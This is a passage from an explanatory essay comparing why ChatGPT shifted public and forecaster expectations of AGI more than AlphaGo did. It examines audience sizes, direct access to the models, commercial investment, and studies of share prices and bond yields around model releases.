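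GPT-3 made that guess unnecessary in 2020 by providing the broad system. AlphaGo had already shown how to take a network from competent to better than any human player, and the two together were stronger evidence than either alone. Few people outside the field drew that conclusion, because most had not noticed GPT-3, even though it was general in much the same way as ChatGPT.

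## How much comes from people using it themselves?

GPT-3 could already attempt a wide range of written tasks in 2020, but few people outside the technology industry ever used it. The public had even less contact with AlphaGo, which only top professionals played against. ChatGPT was free, ran in a web browser and answered whatever the user asked. Direct use explains much of the public attention ChatGPT received. It explains changes in AGI forecasts less well, because one of the largest followed the announcement of models that most forecasters could not use. Hardly anyone has measured how using a chatbot affects a person's expectations of AI.

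### How many people watched AlphaGo?

Writers often give the audience for the Seoul match as 280 million, sometimes for the whole world and sometimes for China alone. Kai-Fu Lee used the number for Chinese viewers of the five games and gave no source. Google DeepMind puts the worldwide audience at over 200 million. That doesn't rule out 280 million, but the company would be unlikely to understate the audience for its own match by so much.

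The counts from March 2016 are smaller. In a blog post straight after the match, Google reported that tens of millions of people had watched live streams in China and that a hashtag about the match had received 200 million pageviews on Weibo, a Chinese social network. Nina Haikara, writing for the University of Toronto, reported that more than 60 million Chinese viewers watched the first game. Google later gave the same number for people in China who had watched the match online.

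The larger totals may be based on these figures. Five games with about 60 million viewers each would make 300 million viewings, so the 280 million could be the sum of all five audiences, counting anyone who watched every game five times. DeepMind's 200 million matches the number of Weibo pageviews, which includes repeat visits by the same person. Both explanations are guesses, and television viewers in South Korea and Japan would add to any worldwide total. The 60 million for China has the best support, but even that probably includes people who watched only a few minutes of a game that lasted hours.

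Few of the viewers were in the West. A little over 100,000 people watched the first game on YouTube with English commentary, according to International Business Times' *DeepMind’s AI Program AlphaGo Beats Go World Champion Lee Se-dol*, and Lee thought most Americans had barely noticed the match. This may be part of the reason ChatGPT changed Western opinion more. The Wuzhen match of 2017 probably had a smaller audience even in China. Sixth Tone reported that neither the state broadcaster CCTV nor the video site Youku showed it, and that keen fans followed it through side channels.

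Most viewers also needed someone to explain the games, because an ordinary person can't judge a professional Go position. *When AI Becomes Routine* (Kwak, 2026) quotes a South Korean commentator who suggested live during the first game in Seoul, which AlphaGo went on to win, that AI might take longer to catch up with humans than people had thought. Google noted in a post that searches for the rules of Go rose in the United States and sales of Go boards rose in Korea, but playing Go at home taught people nothing about AlphaGo. Google also said in the post that a machine able to do the full range of human intellectual tasks was still a long way off.

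No poll seems to have asked viewers what they expected of AI before and after the Seoul match. On 28 January 2016, the day after DeepMind announced Fan Hui's defeat, YouGov (2016) told 4,389 British adults about AlphaGo's win and asked whether computers would become as intelligent as humans in the next 100 years. No answer got more than 28%. The poll took place six weeks before the Seoul match, so respondents had heard of AlphaGo but had not yet watched it play.

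### How many people used ChatGPT?

On 5 December 2022, five days after ChatGPT's release, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that it had passed one million users. The widely quoted figure of 100 million monthly users in January 2023 was an estimate by analysts at the Swiss bank UBS. They based it on Similarweb's website traffic data, which suggested about 13 million visitors a day that month. OpenAI itself reported 100 million weekly users in November 2023, 400 million in February 2025 and 800 million in October 2025. The weekly figures count someone who asked one question the same as someone who asked several hundred.

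On these figures, AlphaGo had the bigger audience at first. In a single day, 60 million people in China saw some of the first game, more than four times ChatGPT's estimated daily visitors two months after its release. But the match was over in a week, while people kept using ChatGPT and asking it new questions.

In a Pew Research Center survey in March 2023, 58% of American adults had heard of ChatGPT and 14% had tried it. So only about a quarter of those who knew of ChatGPT had used it when that spring's open letters and polls showing worry about AI appeared. Americans had far more direct contact with ChatGPT than with Sputnik, but newspapers, television and friends must still have shaped most people's opinions, as they did in 1957. By early 2025, 34% of adults had used ChatGPT, according to Pew.

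### A general model that few people tried

In June 2020 OpenAI gave approved developers access to GPT-3 through an API (application programming interface), which let other software send text to the model and receive its reply. By March 2021 more than 300 applications used it. In November 2021 the company dropped its waiting list, so anyone in a supported country could sign up and try the model on a web page called the Playground.

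The public could use GPT-3 through OpenAI's Playground a year before ChatGPT, but few people did. The Playground looked like a tool for programmers, with sliders for technical settings, and it charged for text once a free allowance ran out. The model also often needed a carefully worded prompt to do what the user wanted.

People outside the field mostly knew GPT-3 from examples that someone else had picked. In September 2020 the *Guardian* published an opinion article under the model's name. The editors explained in a note below it that they had combined the best parts of eight versions, so a sceptical reader could reasonably wonder how good the rest was.

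Doubts of this kind can greatly weaken evidence. In the earlier illustration, ChatGPT's likelihood ratio of 4 came from chances of 40% and 10% that so broad a system would appear. Someone who only reads the news has to allow for hype as well. Suppose newspapers would announce such a system 90% of the time if it existed and 30% of the time if it did not. The chance of seeing the announcement is then

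0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.54 if human-level AI is coming by 2036, and

0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.36 if it is not.

The ratio drops from 4 to 1.5. A reader who began at 20% should move to about 27% after reading the news, but to 50% after trying the system and finding it as broad as reported. These invented numbers illustrate how wider access could change many people's minds without any technical advance. Letting the public play against AlphaGo would not have had this effect, because nobody doubted that it had beaten Lee Sedol.

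### What OpenAI's staff thought was new

Jan Leike, who then helped lead OpenAI's work on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), told *MIT Technology Review* in March 2023 that ChatGPT was not fundamentally more capable than the company's earlier models. The same basic models had been available through the API for almost a year. He thought OpenAI had made progress by making the system easier to access, able to hold a conversation and more likely to do what people wanted. Several colleagues said its popularity had surprised them. Altman had made a similar point in January, when he recalled expecting an outside developer to build a product like ChatGPT with the models already on sale.

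The account from OpenAI's staff, who had no obvious motive for playing down their own product, is the best evidence that access mattered. OpenAI sold developers a model with roughly the same abilities for months, and the public ignored it. When OpenAI released a free chat window, it had a million users in five days. The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of access, because the extra training for conversation also improved the answers. It also shows only a change in public attention. Metaculus forecasters, many of whom already knew the older models, changed their forecasts only slightly at first.

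Free access to a chatbot was not enough by itself either. In August 2022 Meta put BlenderBot 3, a free general chatbot, online for adults in the United States. It made news mainly for insulting Meta's chief executive and changed few people's expectations of AI. ChatGPT gave much better answers, so people who tried it had reason to be impressed.

### Go programs for every player

Soon after DeepMind retired AlphaGo, Go players could run similar programs themselves, though these programs only played Go. In late 2017 volunteers began to train Leela Zero, a free program based on DeepMind's published description of AlphaGo Zero, and KataGo followed in 2019. A player with a suitable computer could now use a program stronger than any human to analyze any position.

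Some players had accepted AI before that. MIT Technology Review's *China's Go Masters and Researchers Are Optimistic about the Country's AI Future* describes Jianlun Qian, who taught Go to young children in Wuzhen. He felt a sense of crisis after the Seoul match and feared for the game. A year later, when Ke Jie lost in Wuzhen, Qian was indifferent to the result and wondered how AI could help him. He also thought the program would "change many things in life", though it only played Go and he had never used it.

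In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) examined more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. They used KataGo to simulate 10,000 game patterns for each move, then compared the player's chance of winning after that move with the chance after the program's preferred move. The quality of human play changed comparatively little for 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo's victory in 2016 and the release of strong programs in 2017.

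Players also left familiar sequences earlier in the game. On the researchers' index, a new move was about 0.61 points worse than a familiar one before the strong programs arrived, and about 0.09 points worse afterwards. Memorising the programs' moves can't fully explain the improvement, because players also improved on the roughly 60% of moves that differed from KataGo's choice, and in replies to opponents who had just departed from the program's line. But Shin and colleagues treat 2016 and 2017 as one event, so they can't separate the effect of studying AlphaGo's games from that of having a program at home.

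Kwak's study covers what people said about the programs. It uses 609 videos of Korean Go commentary from 2016 to 2025, about 1,900 hours in all, from television channels and from professionals who stream on YouTube. Kwak transcribed them by computer and searched for sentences that named AI or gave its readings, such as a percentage chance of winning. Only one channel, BadukTV, had videos from the whole decade:

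| Period on BadukTV | Sentences that named AI or gave its readings | Of these, only named AI | Of these, only gave readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–February 2016 | Effectively none | | |
| March 2016–December 2017 | 0.38% | 76.4% | 23.6% |
| 2018–2020 | 1.35% | 40.9% | 55.5% |
| 2021–2025 | 2.63% | 50.1% | 46.3% |

In the months after the Seoul match, Go commentators discussed AI as a curiosity. One said that it clearly had weaknesses but that nobody had been able to find them. By the 2020s, commentators mostly used it. In 54 recent broadcasts, an AI program's graph of winning chances was on screen for an average of 98% of the time, but commentators rarely mentioned its source. A typical remark was "It says to block on this side now". Kwak sees this as a sign that the Go world has domesticated AI, though it may partly reflect broadcasters' habit of not describing what viewers can already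 see.

Viewers treated the programs in much the same practical way. In a small sample of live chats, some deferred to the program's evaluations, others complained that KataGo had misread a position, and a few shared results from their own AI tools.

Years of direct access thus changed how professionals played and made AI an ordinary part of their work. Neither study included questions about AGI. If using AI were enough to make people expect human-level AI, Go players should have been among the first to expect it, but nobody has shown that they were.

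A Go program is useful only to people who play Go, whereas almost anyone who reads and writes can find a use for a language model. In *LLMs and the Organization of Scientific Work*, Bianchini and Coroama (2026) attribute these models' importance for organisations to the combination of breadth and ease of use. They studied 117,211 articles in the journal *PLOS ONE* that list what each author did. After ChatGPT's release, fewer authors took part in each kind of task than the earlier trend would suggest, and each author did a narrower range of work. The change was concentrated in teams whose members had never worked together before. They measured it from ChatGPT's release, not from each team's first use of a model, so it may have other causes. If they are right about the combination, it makes little sense to split ChatGPT's effect between access and generality, because each made the other matter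 more.

### Did people need access to change their minds?

Many forecasters changed their expectations without using the models themselves. The steep fall in Metaculus forecasts in April 2022 followed the announcements of DALL-E 2, PaLM and Chinchilla. OpenAI offered DALL-E 2 only to a limited number of invited users, Google didn't give outsiders access to PaLM for almost another year, and DeepMind never released Chinchilla. Most forecasters had only papers and selected examples to go on. People who read such papers regularly can discount the hype, so they would have learned less than others from trying the models.

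Most AI researchers, by contrast, could have been using GPT-3 and its improved successors for months by the summer of 2022, yet their combined forecast for high-level machine intelligence had hardly changed since 2016. Many had probably never tried the models, since a specialist in robot vision, for example, had no particular need to. Even so, access alone doesn't explain why their forecasts had shortened by the autumn of 2023.

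China offers a different test because OpenAI did not make ChatGPT available there. Jiang's *ChatGPT is a ‘moon landing’ moment for AI, Chinese experts say* reported on an online panel about it. Yuan Jinghui, the founder of an AI start-up, thought ChatGPT's leap in language ability was as important as the moon landing, and called language the jewel in the crown of human intelligence. Duan Yitao, chief scientist of the education company Youdao, doubted that similar earlier technologies had contained much real AI, and thought ChatGPT had brought it a step closer. In 2017, Minlie Huang of Tsinghua University had told MIT Technology Review's reporter that AI was still a long way from mastering language, the ability in which ChatGPT's progress later impressed Yuan and Duan.

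Many people were evidently getting around the ban, however. Jiang also reported that Tencent was removing ChatGPT-related apps from its messaging service WeChat, and that Alibaba had taken down accounts for sale on its shopping site Taobao. AI specialists were better placed than most to get access. Yuan and Duan also worked for companies that stood to gain from excitement about AI.

A government can have a national Sputnik moment over an AI system that its citizens have only watched or read about. Chinese leaders and investors reacted to ChatGPT before most of the population could legally use anything like it. The Politburo called for attention to general AI four months before Chinese companies opened their own chatbots to the general public, which they did at the end of August 2023 after regulators had approved them. In South Korea in 2016, the president responded to the AlphaGo shock within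 two days, although almost no South Korean had ever played the program.

Direct use may still have been important to the wider public. Metaculus forecasters, Chinese executives and South Korean ministers all had advisers or expertise of their own. People with neither have more reason to trust a conversation they have had themselves than an expert's opinion of a model they can't see.

### What does using a chatbot do to a person's forecast?

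There is very little evidence on this. No published experiment seems to have measured when people expect AGI both before and after some of them were given a chatbot.

The economists Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang came fairly close to testing this in early 2023. They paid several hundred university-educated professionals to do two short writing tasks from their line of work, and gave a randomly chosen half of them ChatGPT for the second task. Those with ChatGPT worked faster and wrote better. They also became both more worried and more excited about automation. Because the choice was random, using ChatGPT very likely caused the change in attitude. The change suggests that they now thought AI was more powerful, but people can worry more about their jobs without expecting AGI sooner, and Noy and Zhang did not ask when participants expected it.

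Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming surveyed 300 Americans about whether ChatGPT might have experiences. About two thirds thought it possible to some degree, and frequent users were more likely to think so. Using ChatGPT may lead people to this view, or people who already find the technology lifelike may use it more. Fluent conversation can make a system seem more capable than it is, even to an engineer like Google's Blake Lemoine, who said in June 2022 that the company's unreleased chatbot LaMDA was sentient.

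Using ChatGPT could also make a person expect AGI later. A newspaper reader in early 2023 might have seen only its best poems, while a regular user soon found invented references and mistakes in arithmetic. Stephanie Tully, Chiara Longoni and Gil Appel found in 2025 that people who knew less about AI were more likely to see it as magical, and people usually learn something about a tool by using it. The superforecasters who gave very low odds on AGI that winter could have tried ChatGPT, and if they did, they were apparently not persuaded. Korean Go commentators also expressed wonder at AI at first and later treated it as routine.

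People who used ChatGPT probably moved their expectations towards what it could actually do, so those who had expected little of AI shortened their forecasts and those who had believed the headlines lengthened theirs. Someone could have tested this in December 2022 with a few thousand volunteers over a month. It would be much harder now because few potential participants have never used a chatbot.

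## How much comes from commercial stakes?

AlphaGo did not threaten any company's business, and DeepMind took almost six years to put a successor to AlphaGo into full commercial use. ChatGPT alarmed Google within weeks and set off a spending race that has since produced some of the most valuable companies in the world. The money explains why AI stayed in the news after 2023 and why the models kept improving. It explains less of the change in AGI forecasts, much of which came before the new investment could have produced results. Share prices and bond yields also moved after releases of new models, but these movements are better evidence of expected profits than of belief in AGI.

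### What AlphaGo earned

Google bought DeepMind for £400 million in 2014, two years before the Seoul match, so AlphaGo did not attract that money. DeepMind's accounts for the next few years show that it cost its owner far more than it earned. Business Insider reported the figures for 2016. *Alphabet’s DeepMind Takes on Billion-Dollar Debt and Loses $572 Million* (Lanxon, 2019) covers 2017 and 2018, *Google Waives $1.5 Billion DeepMind Loan as AI Costs Mount* (Thomson, 2020) covers 2019, and ITPro's *Alphabet helps DeepMind to turn its first ever profit* covers 2020.

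| Year | Revenue | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | £40.3 million | Loss of £126.6 million (before tax) |
| 2017 | £54.4 million | Loss of £302.2 million |
| 2018 | £102.8 million | Loss of £470.2 million |
| 2019 | £265.5 million | Loss of £476.6 million |
| 2020 | £826.2 million | Profit of £43.8 million |

DeepMind's losses over the first four years total about £1.4 billion, and in 2019 Google waived a loan of £1.1 billion. The 2020 profit is hard to interpret because nearly all of DeepMind's revenue came from other companies in Google's parent group, Alphabet, and a group can set whatever price it likes for internal sales. DeepMind did not explain why its revenue had tripled, and ITPro mentioned a suggestion of "creative" accounting.

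Google's best-known early saving from DeepMind's work came from a data-centre cooling project that began in 2014 and did not use AlphaGo's methods. Evans and Gao (2016) announced the saving in *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%*, four months after the Seoul match. The system used neural networks trained on old sensor readings to predict how efficiently a data centre would run under different settings, without self-play or tree search.

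The first full-scale business use of AlphaGo's line of programs came in February 2022. *YouTube video streaming now using A.I. that mastered chess and Go* (Kahn, 2022) described how engineers adapted MuZero, which learned games without being told the rules, to compress video. To make compression resemble a game, they combined picture quality and file size into one score and gave MuZero a point whenever it beat its previous best on the same video. YouTube then needed about 4% less data to stream a video of the same quality. MuZero handled slideshows badly, allocating data to the transitions instead of the slides, so the engineers added fixed rules for slideshows. DeepMind (2022) called the project a "first step" beyond research settings.

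Google DeepMind's *MuZero, AlphaZero, and AlphaDev* (2023) reports that AlphaZero cut the share of underused hardware in Google's data centres by up to 19% in trials, and that a version called AlphaDev found a way to sort long lists about 1.7% faster. Savings of this size matter to a company as big as Google, but its customers would hardly notice them and no competitor had reason to panic. Tencent and Facebook built strong Go programs of their own, but neither company got anything to sell from them.

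### China's 48%

AlphaGo may have done more for Chinese start-ups than for DeepMind. AI start-ups around the world raised over $12.5 billion in 2017, of which Chinese companies received 48% and American ones 38%, according to figures from the research firm CB Insights (Peng, 2018, *Chinese Startups Hauled In Half of 2017 Global AI Funding*). The Chinese share had been only 11.3% in 2016 (*China is winning the AI arms race*). Kai-Fu Lee presented the 48% as investors' response to the New Generation Plan, which he had already linked to AlphaGo. Newsweek repeated the figure in 2019 and described it as a result of China's Sputnik moment.

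The 48% figure does not support the story very well. The State Council published its plan in July 2017, more than halfway through the year. Lee described the 48% as the share that Chinese venture capitalists invested, but CB Insights counted what Chinese start-ups received, and American investors took part in 20 of those deals. Newsweek also reported that private investors had put $4.5 billion into Chinese AI over five years, which is less than the $6 billion that 48% of $12.5 billion would give for 2017 alone.

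A few very large deals produced most of the total. Chinese companies accounted for only 9% of deals that year, according to The Verge's *China Overtakes US in AI Startup Funding* (2018). China's lead was much narrower, at $4.9 billion to $4.4 billion, in another count that Dai reported in the South China Morning Post. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) also included mergers and acquisitions, which are rarer in China, and found that this significantly reduced the Chinese share.

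Face recognition benefited most clearly. Peng counted 41 deals worth $1.6 billion in computer vision, software that interprets images. Three Chinese companies, Face++, SenseTime and CloudWalk, raised $1.245 billion between them. They sold to China's $15 billion security-camera market and to companies that let customers pay by showing their faces. Two chip makers, Cambricon and Horizon, raised $100 million each. The start-up with the most funding on CB Insights' list of promising AI companies was ByteDance, with $3.1 billion in total, according to Fortune (2018). ByteDance was best known for apps that choose news and videos for their users, and it might not have counted as an AI company under a stricter definition.

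None of these businesses depended on a program that could play Go. A face-recognition network learns from labelled photographs, without playing against itself or searching through moves. AlphaGo's networks did process the board much as an image-recognition network processes a picture, but DeepMind had borrowed that design from image recognition. The company behind Face++ was founded in 2011 and SenseTime in 2014, both before AlphaGo's 2016 match. AlphaGo could still have helped them by promoting neural networks to investors who knew little about them. Lee wrote that some founders were "simply rebranding" their companies to benefit from the excitement.

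The excitement did not last. Later CB Insights figures, reported in the South China Morning Post's *China's AI start-ups are closing more funding deals*, show that Chinese companies raised about $4.7 billion of the world's $22.1 billion in 2018 (21%) and $2.9 billion of $26.6 billion in 2019 (11%), which returned China's share to its 2016 level. CSET similarly found that Chinese investment roughly quintupled between 2015 and 2017 and then fell most of the way back. An investment manager told AVCJ, a publication on Asian private equity, that more than half of Chinese AI companies had valuations above 1 billion yuan, while over three quarters had annual revenue below 100 million yuan.

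The boom in Chinese AI investment looks like a short-lived bet on particular products, above all cameras that recognise people. Investors could make that bet without any opinion on AGI. Brookings' *What investment trends reveal about the global AI landscape* reports that security and biometrics received 13% of disclosed Chinese AI investment from 2015 to 2019, about twice the American share.

### Code red

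In 2021 Google had a chatbot comparable to ChatGPT, called LaMDA, but had not released it to the general public. Google earned about $162 billion from search advertising in 2022, and a chatbot that answers questions directly could reduce that income by giving people less reason to look through a page of links and adverts. In December 2022 Google's management declared a "code red". *One Small Step for Generative AI, One Giant Leap for AGI* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) attributes this to the threat to Google's search engine.

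On 23 January 2023 Microsoft announced a new multiyear investment in OpenAI. Microsoft didn't give the exact sum, but press reports put it at up to $10 billion and valued OpenAI at about $29 billion. Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, on 6 February, and Microsoft presented a Bing search engine with a chatbot the next day. On 8 February, after people noticed a false statement about a telescope in an advert for Bard, Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value, well over a hundred times what Google had paid for DeepMind.

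Other companies soon reported that the race was affecting their business. On 24 May Nvidia forecast sales of about $11 billion for the next quarter, more than 50% above analysts' expectations, because customers wanted its chips for AI. Its shares rose 24% the next day, and on 30 May the company's value passed $1 trillion. (*Boardwalk Empire* (2024) conflates the two dates.) Earlier that month Chegg, which sells homework help, had lost nearly half its value in a day after its chief executive said that ChatGPT was hurting growth.

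Microsoft might have invested in OpenAI again even without ChatGPT. It had put $1 billion into the company in 2019, and the *Wall Street Journal* reported in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT's release, that the two were in advanced talks about more funding. ChatGPT more plausibly explains the urgency, the size of the new investment and Google's response.

By late 2026 the sums of money involved were far larger than any that followed AlphaGo. The Associated Press reported that Anthropic sold about $81 billion of shares on 19 November, in the largest stock-market flotation on record. The company was worth roughly $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day of trading. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of that month, according to the *Wall Street Journal*.

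### Did money create the belief, or belief the money?

The commercial explanation for ChatGPT's larger effect is that when a product threatens an established business, the threatened company and its rivals spend heavily in response. Their spending pays for better models and more publicity, and people who see either then expect AGI sooner. AlphaGo did not start this process because no large company depended on Go for its income.

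For ChatGPT, the first two steps are well documented, but the third took longer than the forecasts took to change. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, three months before it released ChatGPT, so the money ChatGPT attracted can't have paid for that training. PaLM, which impressed Geoffrey Hinton, was even older. In the spring of 2023, the race could influence expectations mainly through publicity and by hurrying companies into releasing what they already had, such as Bard.

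The last step is doubtful as well. Spending on AI rose enormously between 2023 and early 2026, and the models became far more capable. Yet the Metaculus date for strong AGI was slightly later in February 2026 than in the weeks after GPT-4. Forecasters may have expected the spending all along and so had no reason to change their dates.

The causation could also run the other way, from expectations of AGI to investment, since a few people who already took AGI seriously paid for both AlphaGo and ChatGPT. DeepMind's founders wanted to build general AI, and Google bought the company for £400 million when it had almost no revenue, then covered its losses for years. OpenAI's founders had the same aim in 2015. When Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, the two companies announced that they would work together towards AGI.

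These two accounts are compatible. Investors who believed in AGI financed the research, ChatGPT then revealed a large market, and that market attracted investors who didn't need a view on AGI. A cloud company may order Nvidia's chips only because its competitors are ordering them and its customers are asking for chatbots. The amount invested after 2022 is therefore a poor measure of how many people had come to believe in AGI.

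Sceptics add that a company raising money gains from talk of AGI. The Next Web reported that OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion. Investors will cover losses like that only if they expect very large profits later, and a machine that can do most office work is about the most profitable thing anyone could promise them. The Information reported in December 2024 that Microsoft and OpenAI had even agreed to define AGI by profit, as AI systems able to generate at least $100 billion. A very popular product could meet that definition while falling far short of human ability at most tasks.

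The financial interests of AI company heads are a good reason to discount their predictions, but not evidence that they are wrong. Going by Todd's review of recent forecasts, anyone who ignored them for that reason would have made worse predictions, at least on matters such as test scores and revenue. Financial interests also can't explain the most important changes of mind in 2022 and 2023. Metaculus users had no company to finance, Yoshua Bengio worked at a university, and Hinton left Google before he gave his warnings.

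The need to raise money may help explain why the tone differed after the two events. In March 2016, when Google played down AGI, DeepMind had one rich owner and did not have to persuade outside investors that AGI was near. OpenAI and Anthropic have had to raise money from outsiders repeatedly, so newspaper readers have heard much more about AGI from the companies themselves.

### Share prices after ChatGPT's release

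Investors lose money if they are wrong, so economists have looked to market prices for more trustworthy evidence of what people expected. Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang (2023), in *Generative AI and Firm Values*, studied American share prices after 30 November 2022. They had GPT-3.5 assess 19,265 task descriptions from a database of occupations. A task counted as exposed if a tool like ChatGPT, or software built on one, could at least halve the time it took without lowering the quality. They then used public profiles on sites such as LinkedIn to estimate which occupations each company employed, and so how exposed its workforce was.

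Next they sorted the companies into five groups by exposure and calculated the return on an "Artificial Minus Human" portfolio, which buys shares in the most exposed fifth and bets against the least exposed fifth. For two weeks after ChatGPT's release, this portfolio gained over 0.4% a day. In a later version, Eisfeldt and colleagues put the two-week gain at 5%. By 31 March 2023 the gain was 9.4%, according to the UCLA Anderson Review.

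Among companies in the same industry, the most exposed fifth still gained more than 0.4% a day and the least exposed lost about 0.25%, so the effect did not come simply from technology shares doing well. The pattern varied by industry, though. Finance shares fell overall, but the more exposed finance companies did better than the rest. In real estate, the more exposed companies did worse.

All of this rests on one date, and ChatGPT was not the only news that day. Jerome Powell, the chairman of the Federal Reserve, signalled that interest rates would rise more slowly, and American shares jumped. The researchers adjusted for movements in the market as a whole, but that solves only part of the problem, because companies with many office workers and few factories may respond to interest rates differently from other companies. The gap between the two groups also kept widening for weeks, perhaps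 because investors needed time to understand ChatGPT or because later news added to it.

Even if ChatGPT caused the whole gain, investors need not have thought about AGI, only that a useful tool would let some companies get more work done with fewer staff. The portfolio subtracts one group of shares from another, so it also cancels out any rise or fall common to both groups, where a belief in AGI might show most clearly. Someone who expected AGI soon might not have wanted shares in the exposed companies. If a machine could do most of their employees' work, new competitors could use the same machine, and the savings would go to customers.

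*The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) uses a newer measure, how closely a company's share price moves with growth in the use of AI models on the marketplace OpenRouter. Buying the most exposed shares and betting against the least exposed earned 0.6% a week, or 0.34% excluding weeks when a leading laboratory released a model. More than half of the return therefore did not depend on release dates. The exposure was most positive in retail, which again suggests that investors were thinking about sales and costs.

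*Boardwalk Empire* cites a test in the opposite direction. After Italy banned ChatGPT on 31 March 2023, Italian stocks underperformed similar companies elsewhere in Europe by 1.3% over three days. That seems far too large an effect for the loss of a four-month-old chatbot, and Italy lifted the ban four weeks later. Other news from those days probably contributed.

### What bonds might reveal about AGI

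Government bonds are a better place to look for belief in AGI, because their payments do not depend on which companies profit from it. A simple model of interest rates explains the idea:

r ≈ ρ + p + γg

Here *r* is the real interest rate (after inflation), and ρ measures how impatient people are. The term *p* is the yearly chance of an event that makes savings worthless, because either everyone is dead or everything is abundant. The term *g* is expected yearly growth in consumption, and γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If γ is 2, investors who raised their growth forecast from 2% to 5% would want real interest rates six percentage points higher. So both hopes and fears about AGI should push rates up. Uncertainty pushes them down, because worried people save more.

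In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2026) looked at 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. They compared yields on American government bonds (the interest rates that bond prices imply) around these dates with yields around thousands of sets of random dates from the same years. Long-term yields fell around the releases, by more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks.

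They corrected for testing many bonds at once. Random dates would produce a result this extreme about 4% of the time using 15 trading days on either side of a release, and 13% of the time using 30 days on either side. The evidence was stronger when they divided the releases by how the median date for AGI on Metaculus moved afterwards. Yields fell clearly around the 17 releases after which the date moved earlier, and showed no clear change around the 13 after which it moved later.

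The link with AGI forecasts makes the study interesting, but yields moved in the wrong direction. Under the study's simple model, the average release lowered either expected growth by 0.049 percentage points a year or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by 0.098 points. It would be strange if better AI models made investors expect slower growth, or made them think both catastrophe and abundance were less likely.

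Andrews and Farboodi therefore discuss other explanations. AI might mostly enrich people who already save a lot and would then buy more safe bonds. It might also improve the government's finances and so make its debt safer, as thetwocents argued in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*. In both cases, yields could fall while investors expected faster growth. Neither the S&P 500 nor Nvidia's share price moved clearly around the same dates, which is odd if the releases brought important news about AI.

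Björkegren (2026), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, added open models, which anyone can download and modify, for a total of 47. Yields fell by about 0.1 percentage points around closed releases and rose by about as much around open ones, so the average effect was close to zero. He did not find that the response depended much on whether the Metaculus date had moved earlier or later, which conflicts with the most important result in the other study. Open and closed models use similar technology, so if investors were mainly updating on AGI, both kinds should have moved yields in the same direction. The difference fits better with concern about who will earn the profits, though with so few releases it could also be a coincidence.

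Andrews and Farboodi tried to measure belief in "transformative" AI, which they define as AI with a large and lasting effect on living standards or on the risk of extinction. A very useful narrow technology could meet the living-standards part of that definition. Their study also can't isolate the effect of ChatGPT, which was only one of the 30 dates. Yields typically began to fall two or three weeks before a release, perhaps because outside testers had early access. That explanation hardly fits ChatGPT, because its success surprised even its makers.

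### Nobody has studied March 2016

No comparable study seems to exist of AlphaGo's effect on bonds, Alphabet's shares or the shares of small South Korean companies that traders treated as AI stocks. Such a study would be hard to do well. Public forecasters favoured AlphaGo before the first game, so the victory was only partly news. The third and fourth games took place on a weekend, when the markets were closed. American shares were also recovering from a fall that had ended in February, and the Federal Reserve met the day after the last game.

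The better date would be 27 January 2016, when DeepMind announced without warning that AlphaGo had beaten Fan Hui. An economist could still apply Eisfeldt and colleagues' method to that week, to see whether shares in companies whose work the new techniques could speed up rose more than other shares. South Korean AI stocks would be less useful, even in March. Korean traders often buy small companies as "theme stocks" when a subject is in the news, hoping to sell them at a higher price within days. A sharp rise would show that these traders expected other people to be excited about AI, which was already clear from the headlines.
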